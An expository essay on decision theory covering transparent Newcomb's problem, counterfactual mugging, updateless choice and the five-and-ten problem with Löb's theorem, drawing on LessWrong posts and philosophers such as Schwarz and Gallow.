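Leong had always found it shaky to require an agent to forget a box she can see, and by then had given up the erasure framing. The new proposal replaces "she sees a full box" with "she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". Logically, this is much the same as dropping the assumption, because we already knew that the predictor simulates her. But Leong thinks the new version is easier to defend as the same problem, and concludes that thinking in terms of erasure had been "incredibly misleading". On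 this view, social convention determines what counts as the same problem, but that gives a two-boxer no reason to adopt the convention. *Reference Post*, published a few months later, still lists erasure as one way of constructing counterfactuals, so Leong seems to have abandoned the framing more than the method.

shminux had proposed something similar in 2018, when he argued that logical counterfactuals are "low-res". A low-resolution model leaves out detail, so that more than one act is consistent with it, much as "undecided, with an exam tomorrow" was consistent with both studying and the beach. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* acknowledges the similarity, but Leong wanted to forget specific information that doesn't affect the outcome, and not merely to add noise to the model. The transparent boxes show why this matters. If we blur only the agent's disposition and leave the million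 in plain view, the model allows a two-boxer to walk off with $1,001,000. Low resolution makes room for a second act, but something else has to determine what that act would earn.

### A rule about something that can't happen

Erasure does not remove a deeper difficulty, which is that it is unclear what the predictor is predicting when the agent is a two-boxer. The predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what the agent would do if she saw it full, but there is no possible world in which a two-boxer sees it full.

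*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, another post by Leong, works through this difficulty using a problem called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $50 once he is there. Being left in the desert is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is perfect, she never gives a lift to someone who never pays. So if we suppose that such a person is in town, we contradict ourselves. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we could prove both that he pays and that he doesn't.

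One solution might be to let the driver make mistakes. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if she draws 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Then a person who never pays could reach town, and we can ask what he would do there. But an agent may reasonably want to act differently with a perfect predictor than with an almost perfect one. Alternatively, the driver could check whether it would be coherent for him to be in town. Leong objects that it is unclear what makes an agent incoherent in a place, and that a commitment to refuse payment in an impossible situation seems meaningless.

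Leong fixes this by separating situations from the inputs that describe them. In a simplified version for the boxes, the agent is a program that receives a number, where 1 stands for "the large box is full" and 2 for "the large box is empty". A two-boxing program returns "both" for either number. No two-boxer can be in the situation that 1 describes, but the predictor can still run her program on the number 1. The program returns "both", so the predictor leaves the box empty. A program also need not break down when it receives an input that its own model classes as impossible, because the model could be wrong. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory, which chooses whole policies instead of single acts, already worked in much the same way.

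A defender of pure reality can adopt this repair almost unchanged. The program exists in the actual world, and that actual program returns "both" when given 1. If the predictor runs it, the run is an actual event too. Nobody has to imagine a two-boxer standing in front of a million dollars. Leong points out that the predictor might use high-level reasoning instead of a full simulation, but the reply still holds. What a program returns for a given input is settled whether or not anyone runs it, just as a long multiplication has a result before anyone works it out.

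The idea of an input is harder to apply to people. Nobody has a written program for the woman in front of the boxes, so the claim that she would take both if she saw a million describes a disposition, and many philosophers explain dispositions by counterfactuals. The commenter who criticised erasure also doubted that "input" covers every case, because an agent might learn what she will do from her own reasoning rather than from anything she sees.

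The same commenter offered a reversed version of the problem. Omega cooks the agent a dinner it predicts she will eat, so if it serves her pudding, she can infer that she will eat it. The commenter held that if she dislikes pudding, she should still refuse it, since an agent who refuses pudding is never served any. Leong agreed that one can write a program that nobody could place in such a situation, but denied that an agent already in a situation can literally make it impossible. That denial seems right for an agent with the pudding in front of her.

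This is also where the pure-reality reply runs out. It explains what the predictor does, but each program has only one response to the number 1. To say that a one-boxing program responds well, we have to compare it with a program that responds differently. A designer who hasn't yet decided which program to write can do this without imagining anything contrary to fact. A program that has just received the number 1, and knows that it one-boxes, cannot treat the other response as open. (Agents that learn this from their own source code come up again in the five-and-ten problem.)

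An agent could regain some uncertainty by wondering whether she is the simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers how different simulation schemes affect the reasoning of EDT and CDT agents, and suggests that this uncertainty may be why EDT succeeds. Suppose the agent sees a million and assigns probability *s* to being a simulation whose choice determines whether the real box gets filled. She cares about the real agent's winnings, and expects the real agent to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. One-boxing gains $999,000 if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is not, so it is better even by CDT's formula whenever *s* is above 0.001. But the argument needs a simulation detailed enough for her to mistake herself for it, and Leong thinks a predictor may need to copy only the parts of her mind that make decisions.

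### Taking both boxes on sight

Schwarz defends the opposite answer in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If you see a million in the large box, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If you see that it is empty, you still get $1,000 more by taking both. An FDT agent disregards the money in front of her and asks what would be in the box if FDT recommended two-boxing.

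Schwarz finds this kind of advice insane, and uses a case of blackmail to show why. In his example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

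He also concedes that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life might not want it to give in to blackmail. But the engineer could give the agent different preferences instead of a different decision theory. An agent with enough pride would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than give in, so under CDT it should refuse. This agent would still take both transparent boxes. That doesn't worry Schwarz, because he thinks such a situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

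Schwarz also objects to what FDT asks an agent to suppose. If FDT outputs one-boxing, then it is mathematically false that it outputs two-boxing, and mathematicians who suppose a falsehood are prepared to derive anything from it. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who two-boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. This would bring FDT close to shminux's list of kinds, and to Leong's suggestion of replacing the agent's program with a similar one that returns a different answer. It would avoid the mathematical contradiction, but an agent who sees the million and trusts a perfect predictor still knows that she isn't that kind of agent.

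Schwarz's predictor is very reliable but not perfect, so a few two-boxers collect $1,001,000. With a perfect predictor, none would. CDT would then be advising an agent to do something she knows she won't do, and one might doubt that this is advice at all.

### Deciding when you know the future

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such knowledge raises no new problem for CDT. He uses "foreknowledge" for knowledge caused by the future events it is about, as when an oracle sees what will happen and reports it. The full box doesn't quite fit this definition, since the predictor relied on the agent's past and her act didn't cause the prediction. But Gallow thinks defenders of CDT should treat reliable prediction and reliable foresight alike when either gives an agent the illusion of control.

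In one of Gallow's cases, you and your sister each have a Christmas gift. One contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker, and an oracle announces that the gift you put it on contains the toy. Under EDT, you should put the sticker on your own gift. The same is true under a theory by Christopher Hitchcock, in which you work out the effects of an act before taking the oracle's news into account. Gallow thinks you have no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker can't change what is inside. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her gift when you could already see what it contained, she would seem to be throwing the money away. In the transparent boxes problem, the agent can see the contents herself, which may be why two-boxing seems more compelling there than when the large box is opaque.

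Foreknowledge does force defenders of CDT to construct counterfactuals carefully. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle tells you that it will land tails. If the counterfactual world in which you bet keeps only the coin's 50% chance of heads, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and CDT recommends a bet you know you will lose. To avoid this, Gallow holds fixed everything that is causally independent of the act, including how the coin actually lands, so betting loses $50 for certain.

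A pauper is going into battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he buys the armour, it probably saves his life, so concluding from the oracle's prediction that he should keep his money would repeat the student's mistake in the exam case.

Gallow values survival at 10 and the savings at 1. If *c* is the pauper's probability that he will buy the armour, CDT gives these values:

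- Buying is worth 9 + *c*.
- Not buying is worth 11 − 9*c*.

Buying is better if *c* is above 0.2 and worse if it is below. So CDT recommends whichever act he is sufficiently confident he will perform. Gallow considers this a real problem, but an old one, because CDT's advice also depends on the agent's predictions about herself in Death in Damascus, where no one has foreknowledge.

In the case closest to the transparent boxes, which is simpler, you can have $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says that you should take the $100, because the news hasn't changed what you want or what either choice would get you. He compares this to the case of someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting and tells himself he may as well stay in bed, since he will miss it anyway. The sleeper knows he will miss the meeting only because he is going to act irrationally,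 so he shouldn't take missing it for granted when he decides. If you had taken the $100, either the oracle would have said something else or it would have been wrong.

This is a serious objection to the Triviality Perspective, on which you should take the $1 because no other act is consistent with what you know. Erasure does better, because once we forget the oracle's announcement, taking the $100 is obviously better than taking the $1. Gallow and Leong thus agree that an agent should sometimes set aside knowledge of her own act, but with the transparent boxes they would set aside different things. A defender of CDT who follows Gallow ignores the evidence that the agent will one-box but leaves the million in the box, and so recommends taking both boxes. Leong also removes the million, because it is there only if the agent one-boxes.

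## Counterfactual mugging: paying for an outcome that did not occur

An agent who one-boxes on seeing a full transparent box leaves with the million, so her policy benefits her. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case where the policy with the highest average payoff leaves the agent who follows it poorer.

Omega, who never lies, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on what she does. She had never heard of this game before and will never meet Omega again.

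| | Tails | Heads | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would pay on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The coin landed tails, so in the actual world payers have lost $100 and refusers have lost nothing. If we instead weight heads and tails equally, payers average 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

The pure-reality view therefore contains two methods, which we could mostly treat as one in the earlier problems. We can ask who is better off in the one fixed world, or we can list the possible worlds with their probabilities and compare averages. The student did not know which of the listed worlds she lived in, so she could describe her world only with a weighted list. The agent facing Omega, however, knows that the coin landed tails.

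Nesov asks us to assume that the deal is unique and the coin deterministic, which prevents a defender of pure reality from getting the $4,950 from actual events. Even if quantum mechanics implies many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so almost nobody anywhere receives the $10,000. If Omega instead played with thousands of people and tossed a separate coin for each, about half the coins would land heads, and the payers would actually be richer on average.

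### One world or a weighted list

shminux thought the problem trivial. When Jessica Taylor raised a version of it in 2018, he answered that an agent who doesn't pay lives in the world with the higher payoff, and that it doesn't matter what Omega says or does. This is correct for the world in which the coin landed tails.

But *Decisions are not about changing the world* mostly uses the weighted list. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, for example, shminux supposes that the fare is $1,000, that the driver detects 99% of lies, and that she never turns away an honest passenger. Passengers who would pay lose $1,000, while those who would refuse lose $990,000 on average, because the driver usually leaves them in the desert. shminux concludes that payers have the higher expected payoff before the trip. Once in town, though, passengers who refuse are $1,000 better off than those who pay.

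The conflict is sharpest in XOR blackmail, the case of the termites and the letter demanding $1,000. The table shows who gets the letter, where *p* is again the probability of termites.

| | Termites (probability *p*) | No termites (probability 1 − *p*) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would pay | no letter: −$1,000,000 | letter: −$1,000 | −$1,000,000*p* − $1,000(1 − *p*) |
| Would refuse | letter: −$1,000,000 | no letter: $0 | −$1,000,000*p* |

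On average over all the worlds, refusers are ahead by $1,000(1 − *p*). Among people who receive a letter, however, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, so payers appear to be ahead by $999,000. Suppose *p* is 10% and there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with 100 infested houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 900 payers whose houses are sound and the 100 refusers whose houses are infested, so comparing only the recipients means comparing sound houses with infested ones.

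shminux recommends refusing. He warns that it is easy to forget the payer who has termites and never gets a letter, and he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares turn the problem "on its head" by asking what to do once the letter has arrived, instead of analysing the problem in advance. But if we analyse Omega's game in advance, payers come out $4,950 ahead.

He could reply that some houses have termites and others don't, whereas Nesov's coin landed only one way. But his method counts the worlds the agent can't yet rule out, rather than relying on records. Someone holding the letter has ruled out every world in which no letter came, just as someone who hears "tails" has ruled out heads. If he drops the excluded worlds in both problems, he should refuse Omega and pay the blackmailer, and if he keeps them in both, he should do the opposite. CDT recommends refusing both because paying would neither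 remove termites nor change how the coin landed, but shminux can't use that reason without bringing causes back in.

### Reasons to pay

Everyone more or less agrees that an agent who hears about the game before the toss should commit herself to paying. Nesov suggests she sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refuses to pay Omega. Paying Omega $100 would then be cheaper than refusing, so even a CDT agent would pay. The dispute is about an agent who had no chance to commit in advance.

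One commenter under Nesov's post asks you to imagine that the coin landed heads, and Omega tells you that you would have received $10,000, but it foresaw that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. Another objects that the original situation is different, because the coin has already landed tails and paying can't make the $10,000 any more likely.

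A third commenter offered a more everyday version. A lottery company comes to your door with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed Bob the $100, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend whose favours you may want again, and he would presumably have given you the prize whether or not you would have paid him for a losing ticket, whereas Omega's offer depends on whether you would pay.

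*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his honest probability *q* that the card is high. Suppose Alice loses *q*² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses $0.25. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on low cards, but Bob can tell that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on every high card and $0.50 on average. When she has a low card, showing it would save her $0.25, just as refusing to pay Omega would save the agent $100.

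Replacing Omega with a card player makes the problem less exotic, and bluffing in poker requires this sort of reasoning. But poker players play each other repeatedly and learn each other's habits. In a single game, as Leong noted, Alice has a reason to hide a low card only if Bob is good at predicting her.

Alice has to imagine what the world would be like if she had observed something else, which *Embedded Agency* calls an observation counterfactual. Most of the constructed worlds in the earlier problems differed from the actual world in what the agent does. Here Alice also has to consider a world in which she holds a different card.

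### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Leong was unconvinced by the usual arguments for paying Omega. A refuser can agree that refusing would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But she can object that this is irrelevant because the coin landed tails, and repeating the point about heads doesn't answer that objection.

Leong then changed the game, and another LessWrong writer independently had the same idea. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on the other result. There are four policies:

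| On heads | On tails | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay | Refuse | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead of people who always refuse, however the coin lands. The payers are richer in the actual world, so here we don't need to average over a result that never occurred.

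They are not the richest kind in it, though. If the coin lands tails, someone who pays only on heads gets $10,000. The two responses are like the two prisoners' choices, since refusing is always better by $100 when the other response is held fixed. Paying therefore does better in the actual world only if we leave out people who treat heads and tails differently. There is some reason to leave them out, because the two situations are so alike that whatever persuades an agent in one should persuade her in the other.

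This likeness also led to the main objection, a commenter's argument that paying here is no stranger than one-boxing. An agent who sees tails knows that Omega actually predicted how she would respond to heads, and that her response to tails is very good evidence of that prediction. If *r* is the probability that her two responses match, then under EDT paying is worth $10,000*r* − $100 and refusing is worth $10,000(1 − *r*), so she should pay if *r* is above 0.505. She gets the money herself, and she needn't care about anyone in a world where the coin landed heads. In the original mugging, paying on tails costs her $100 whatever *r* is. An agent can therefore consistently pay in the new game and refuse in the original.

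Leong accepted that, but thought the new game still refutes a principle behind many refusals, that every world we construct must preserve each fact the agent knew before deciding. During the exchange, Leong conceded that the principle alone doesn't lead to refusing, because it fixes how the coin landed but not how the agent would have responded to the other result. Refusing also requires treating the two responses as independent, as CDT does. Leong suggested breaking the link between them by having Omega ask for $200 on tails instead of $100. People who always pay would still gain $9,900 or $9,800, but could less easily infer one response from the other. This doesn't seem to help much, because someone who would give up $100 for the sake of $10,000 would very probably give up $200.

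The new game does show that what an agent would *do* on heads can matter to her after the coin has landed tails. The original problem requires the stronger claim that what she would *get* on heads also matters to her.

The pure-reality view can easily handle the new game, because being a payer and receiving the money are both facts about the actual agent. One commenter remarked that the coin and the request are unnecessary, since Omega could give $9,900 to anyone it recognises as a payer.

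### Choosing without updating

Updateless decision theory, which had a brief mention in connection with the transparent boxes, recommends paying in both games. An ordinary agent who has observed *o* chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*w* | *o*) · u(*w*, *a*)

where *w* ranges over possible worlds, as before, and u(*w*, *a*) is her payoff from doing *a* in *w*. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy π, the one with the highest value of

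Σ P(*w*) · u(*w*, π)

and then does whatever π prescribes for the observation she has made. She still knows that the coin landed tails, and uses this to look up what to do. But she doesn't use it to change the weights, so heads keeps its probability of one half and paying is worth $4,950.

The two formulas differ in two respects, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that an agent needs both changes to act as she would ideally have committed herself to act. She has to choose a rule instead of an act, and she has to stop conditioning on her observations. If she compares rules but still conditions on tails, the rule "pay on tails" is worth −$100, and she refuses. So even if Leong is right that the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma shows we should evaluate policies and not single acts, that alone doesn't give anyone a reason to pay the original mugger.

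Updateless choice also doesn't depend on any one way of constructing counterfactuals. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), choosing by policy is essentially what CDT itself would prescribe to an agent who wants to keep her aims from drifting as she learns more. *Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's original version of FDT as combining updateless choice with a different notion of causation.

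Yudkowsky and Soares defend this way of choosing with three arguments, which they make about the transparent boxes:

- If it is rational to commit oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Commitments take foresight and often cost money, and an agent who simply acts this way doesn't need them.
- New information should never leave a rational agent worse off on average. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so as not to see what is in the boxes.
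- Agents who choose this way get more of what they want.

The first two also apply to Omega's game. If an agent could give Omega a binding answer before hearing how the coin landed, she would agree to pay, and the deal would be worth $4,950 to her. If she will refuse once she hears "tails", she should be willing to spend almost that much to avoid hearing the result before she answers. That is an odd preference, though some defenders of CDT accept such results. Yudkowsky and Soares name Burgess and Joyce as philosophers who think it can be rational to commit now to an act that would be irrational to choose later.

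Yudkowsky and Soares think the third argument gives the other two their force, but it doesn't carry over so easily to counterfactual mugging. In the transparent boxes problem, the one-boxer can point to her million. The agent who pays Omega is $100 poorer than the one who refuses, and she gets "more" only in an average that includes a world she knows isn't hers. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. The definition matters here because refusers do better if we score agents by what they end up with, while payers do better if we use what they could have expected before the toss.

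### The case against updateless choice

An opponent of paying can say that she doesn't care what happens to a version of herself who never existed. Leong challenged defenders of paying to find something wrong with an agent who cares about other versions of herself only when, for all she knows, she might be one of them. The standard reply is that such an agent gets nothing in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. That is true only if she also treats her two responses as independent, which an agent indifferent to her counterfactual selves need not do.

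Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who is already being blackmailed can't choose to avoid it. This objection seems even stronger here, because an agent in the tails world can't choose to be in the world where the coin landed heads.

It is also unclear where the weights should come from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises this problem for the two 0.5s in Nesov's sum. They are the probabilities for someone who knows the rules but not the result, whereas the agent learned both in the same conversation. A defender of paying has to explain why the agent should reason from a state of knowledge she was never in.

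If she goes back further, to before she had heard of Omega, she has to consider other predictors too. A commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise. Being a payer is worth $4,950(1 − *n*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000*n*, so she should be a payer only if *n* is below about 0.33. Nesov's defenders pointed out that only Omega has turned up. That is a good reason for an ordinary agent to ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent isn't supposed to change her weights because of whom she has met. Another reply is that some further predictor might reward payers and is about as likely as No-mega. This may well be right, but her decision about $100 would still depend on her prior opinion of predictors she will never meet.

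*Embedded Agency* calls updateless decision theory an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but adds that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Real agents encounter things they had no concept of before, and so had no earlier probabilities for.

Some commenters tested their commitment to paying by raising the stakes. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed heads. It landed tails, so Omega asks you to murder fifteen people. At least one person agreed to do it. Another replied that anyone who seems to be facing this choice is more likely to have gone insane. That is sensible, but it avoids the question because the problem stipulates that Omega is honest.

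### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Taylor's version of the problem uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay when the digit was odd. The agent has worked out that the digit is odd, and Omega asks for the $100.

We can describe a consistent world in which a coin landed the other way, but no consistent world contains a different digit of pi, so Taylor asked shminux how one would list such a world. An agent who has calculated the digit knows that such a world is impossible. A less capable version of her might still be unsure about the digit, but could that version analyse the rest of the problem correctly without ever finding it out?

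Taylor illustrated the difficulty by supposing that 1 + 1 = 3. It follows at once that 2 = 1 + 1 = 3. But we can also write each 1 as 1 + 1 − 1, which is now 3 − 1, and then 2 = (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. What is true in this "world" depends on the order in which we draw inferences, so it has no definite payoffs for anyone to list. Taylor suspected that logic is the wrong setting for such suppositions. (Agents who reason from false statements about their own programs run into similar trouble in the five-and-ten problem.)

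shminux replied that possible worlds are models in an observer's mind, so both digits are possible for him until he looks the answer up. People can also hold models with faulty arithmetic in them. This explains how someone can be unsure about pi, but it doesn't help the agent who has already done the calculation. Her list contains only worlds in which the digit is odd, and there refusers are better off by $100. shminux had already accepted that answer for the coin.

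Leong questioned whether the coin is so different from the digit of pi. If the universe is deterministic, the coin could not have landed heads either. We can construct a consistent world where it landed heads only because we lack information about the toss, while with pi we lack only the computing power to find the contradiction. Leong also built a version of the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma around the digit. As with the transparent boxes, Omega runs the agent's program on an input, which here represents "the digit is even", and agents who always pay still gain $9,900.

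This handles Omega's prediction, and the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma requires nothing more, because payers gain the same amount whether the digit is odd or even. The original mugging also requires a weight for the digit being even. An updateless agent can set that weight to one half only by reasoning as she would have before doing the calculation, and she has no rule for how much other arithmetic to set aside along with it. She can work out the digit again if she sets aside too little, and she can no longer calculate that paying is worth $4,950 if she sets aside too much.

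## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can work out its own act

An agent that calculates a digit of pi rules out every other value for that digit. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can rule out its own options in the same way. The agent is a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only aim is to get as much money as possible. It obviously should take the $10, but *Embedded Agency* shows how having its own source code and being able to prove theorems about it can lead it to take the $5.

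The program spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves such a statement with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Its proofs can use the rules of its universe, which pays $5 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10, so one would expect it to find no proof that leads it to take the $5.

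The trouble comes from how the program's logic treats "if". "If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the statement is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. So if the program takes the $5, "if I take $10, I get $0" is true, and so is "if I take $10, I get a million dollars".

### How the program comes to take the $5

Let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The program can reason as follows:

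1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then my search will find it, and I will take the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. I will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. I will not take the $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

This seems harmless, since it only describes what follows if S has a proof. But the logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that gets from step 5 to S itself. Löb's theorem is that if a system of axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

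□(□S → S) → □S

So S does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5, and S is then true.

Löb showed that a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. His argument uses a self-referential sentence G that amounts to "if G has a proof, then S". Suppose G has a proof. The system can verify that proof, so it can prove that G has one, and combining this with G gives a proof of S. By step 5, S is true if it has a proof, so S is true. We have shown that if G has a proof, then S, which is G itself. This proves G, so G has a proof, and S follows.

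*Embedded Agency* calls the result a spurious proof. The program takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring it nothing, a claim that is true only because it takes the $5. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the program takes the $10 by default if it stops early and takes the $5 only if it searches long enough to find this proof.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that step 2 needs "this particular search finds a proof of S", not just "S has a proof". This is a real gap in the argument when the search is short. However, Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so limiting the search is not enough to make the program safe.

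Others blame the program's design. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that its rule is equivalent to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", because a proof that it takes the $5 also vacuously proves that if it takes the $10, it gets $0. Being able to prove that you will do something is not a good reason to do it. This is a good diagnosis, but it leaves open what the program should try to prove instead. The program needs a statement about taking the $10 that isn't true just because it takes the $5. The "if" of ordinary logic can't express such a statement, and a counterfactual is the obvious candidate.

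Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 can't calculate the expected value of taking the $10, because it would have to divide by zero. A student who was certain she wouldn't study would have the same problem. Students are rarely that certain, but a program may be able to find out what it will do by reading its own code. Someone who hasn't read the code can still list two worlds and see that programs that take the $10 do better, but the program itself may have ruled out one of those worlds before comparing them.

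### Keeping both acts open

One remedy is to add a rule that if the program proves it won't do something, it immediately does that thing. People who design such agents call this playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. The program knows that its universe pays $10 for taking the $10, so a proof that taking the $10 brings $0 would also show that the program doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, contradicting the proof. If the program's axioms are consistent, there is no such proof, and the program takes the $10.

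The chicken rule stops the agent from ruling out any of its acts in advance, as the pure-reality view requires, without adding counterfactuals. It also makes the agent do something terrible if it ever proves that it won't. If its axioms are consistent, the agent will never find such a proof, but no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Another remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally. Suppose it tosses a coin to pick a bill in one of every hundred decisions. On average, it will then take the $10 in at least one of every two hundred decisions, and will get $10 each time. It then has an ordinary conditional expectation for both acts. This adds no counterfactuals either, because the agent sometimes does take the $10.

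*An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that random acts don't work when a predictor can't tell which acts are random. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees only what the agent usually does. An agent that usually two-boxes gets $1,000, but gets nothing when it one-boxes at random, because the opaque box is empty. An agent that usually one-boxes gets $1,000,000, but gets $1,001,000 when it two-boxes at random. In both cases the agent's experience favours two-boxing by $1,000, even though agents that usually one-box are far richer.

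The agent may also be able to tell whether it is about to act at random. The post describes a test environment in which an agent starts with an accurate prior about its own behaviour, then makes an observation that may reveal whether this is one of the random occasions. If the agent ignores the observation, it can form expectations for every act, but it loses any other information the observation contains. An agent that uses the observation may learn that this is not a random occasion, and then some acts have probability zero again. Leong faced much the same choice with the transparent boxes, where the agent had to forget something useful to have a second option.

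A commenter under the post called random acts a hack and thought a good theory should need only the natural uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking. Someone else objected that nearly all algorithms for repeated choices try options that look inferior. The first commenter replied that those trials provide information for later rounds, whereas in a one-off decision randomness only makes the expectations well defined. Trials can also be dangerous, as Abram Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

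### Taylor's two proposals

Jessica Taylor illustrates the problem with a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes act X when it could apparently have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations, and A returns X. If the robot could have taken Y, there should be a possible world in which A returns Y. But mathematics determines A's output on those observations, so A cannot return Y in any consistent world. Taylor suggests two ways to do without such worlds.

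Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, only facts about its actual acts and observations. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can use the "if" of ordinary logic, rather than a counterfactual, to look for the act with the best guaranteed result. This is close to shminux's position.

Taylor sees it as a drawback that these "if" statements quickly stop being useful. Once the robot knows it will take X, every statement about what happens if it takes Y is vacuously true. An observer with more time to think may already know what the robot will do, so one agent may be unable to judge whether another's act was good. Spurious proofs also remain a danger, because a robot that becomes certain of its act too early can prove anything about the alternative.

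Under the other proposal, policy-dependent source code, if the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked at its code. This world is consistent but contrary to fact, so the proposal belongs to the augmented-reality view. It also requires backtracking, since the programmers must have written B instead of A. The proposal avoids the spurious proof, which relies on the fact that this particular code returns $5, because the agent no longer supposes that it has this code when it considers taking the $10.

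Demski objected to Taylor that a world with a different program may differ from ours in other ways too. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and going left has always paid $10. An agent that still goes right probably has an unusual history, and may live in an unusual world where going right pays $100. The actual agent might then go right as well, although nothing in its experience suggests that this would pay. Taylor replied that it would be even stranger to suppose that a program known to maximise its payoff goes right when left is clearly better. She also compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion, which seems apt because going right would be evidence of an unusual origin but couldn't cause it.

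Another commenter suggested changing as little as possible, by supposing that the robot has a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea. This version avoids worlds with strange histories as long as one doesn't ask how the robot got the altered program. But it amounts to an intervention on the code, so the theorist again has to choose between intervention and backtracking.

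### Demski's bets and the Troll Bridge

Demski proposes testing counterfactuals by whether someone could exploit an agent who uses them. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw one-boxing. Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Her conditional expectation for taking both is $1, since the opaque box will be empty if she does. But if she holds the contents fixed, as CDT requires, her counterfactual expectation for taking both is $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6.

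Demski claims to be able to make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they can cost her money and can't earn her any. For this agent, it might work like this:

1. Before she chooses, she sells someone the right to whatever she gets from the boxes if she takes both, for $1.10. The deal is void if she takes one. Given that she takes both, she will get $1 from them, so she expects to gain 10 cents.
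2. As she is about to choose, the buyer offers to sell the right back to her for $5.90, and this deal is also void if she takes one box. She thinks that if she were to take both boxes, she would get $6 on average, so she again expects to gain 10 cents.

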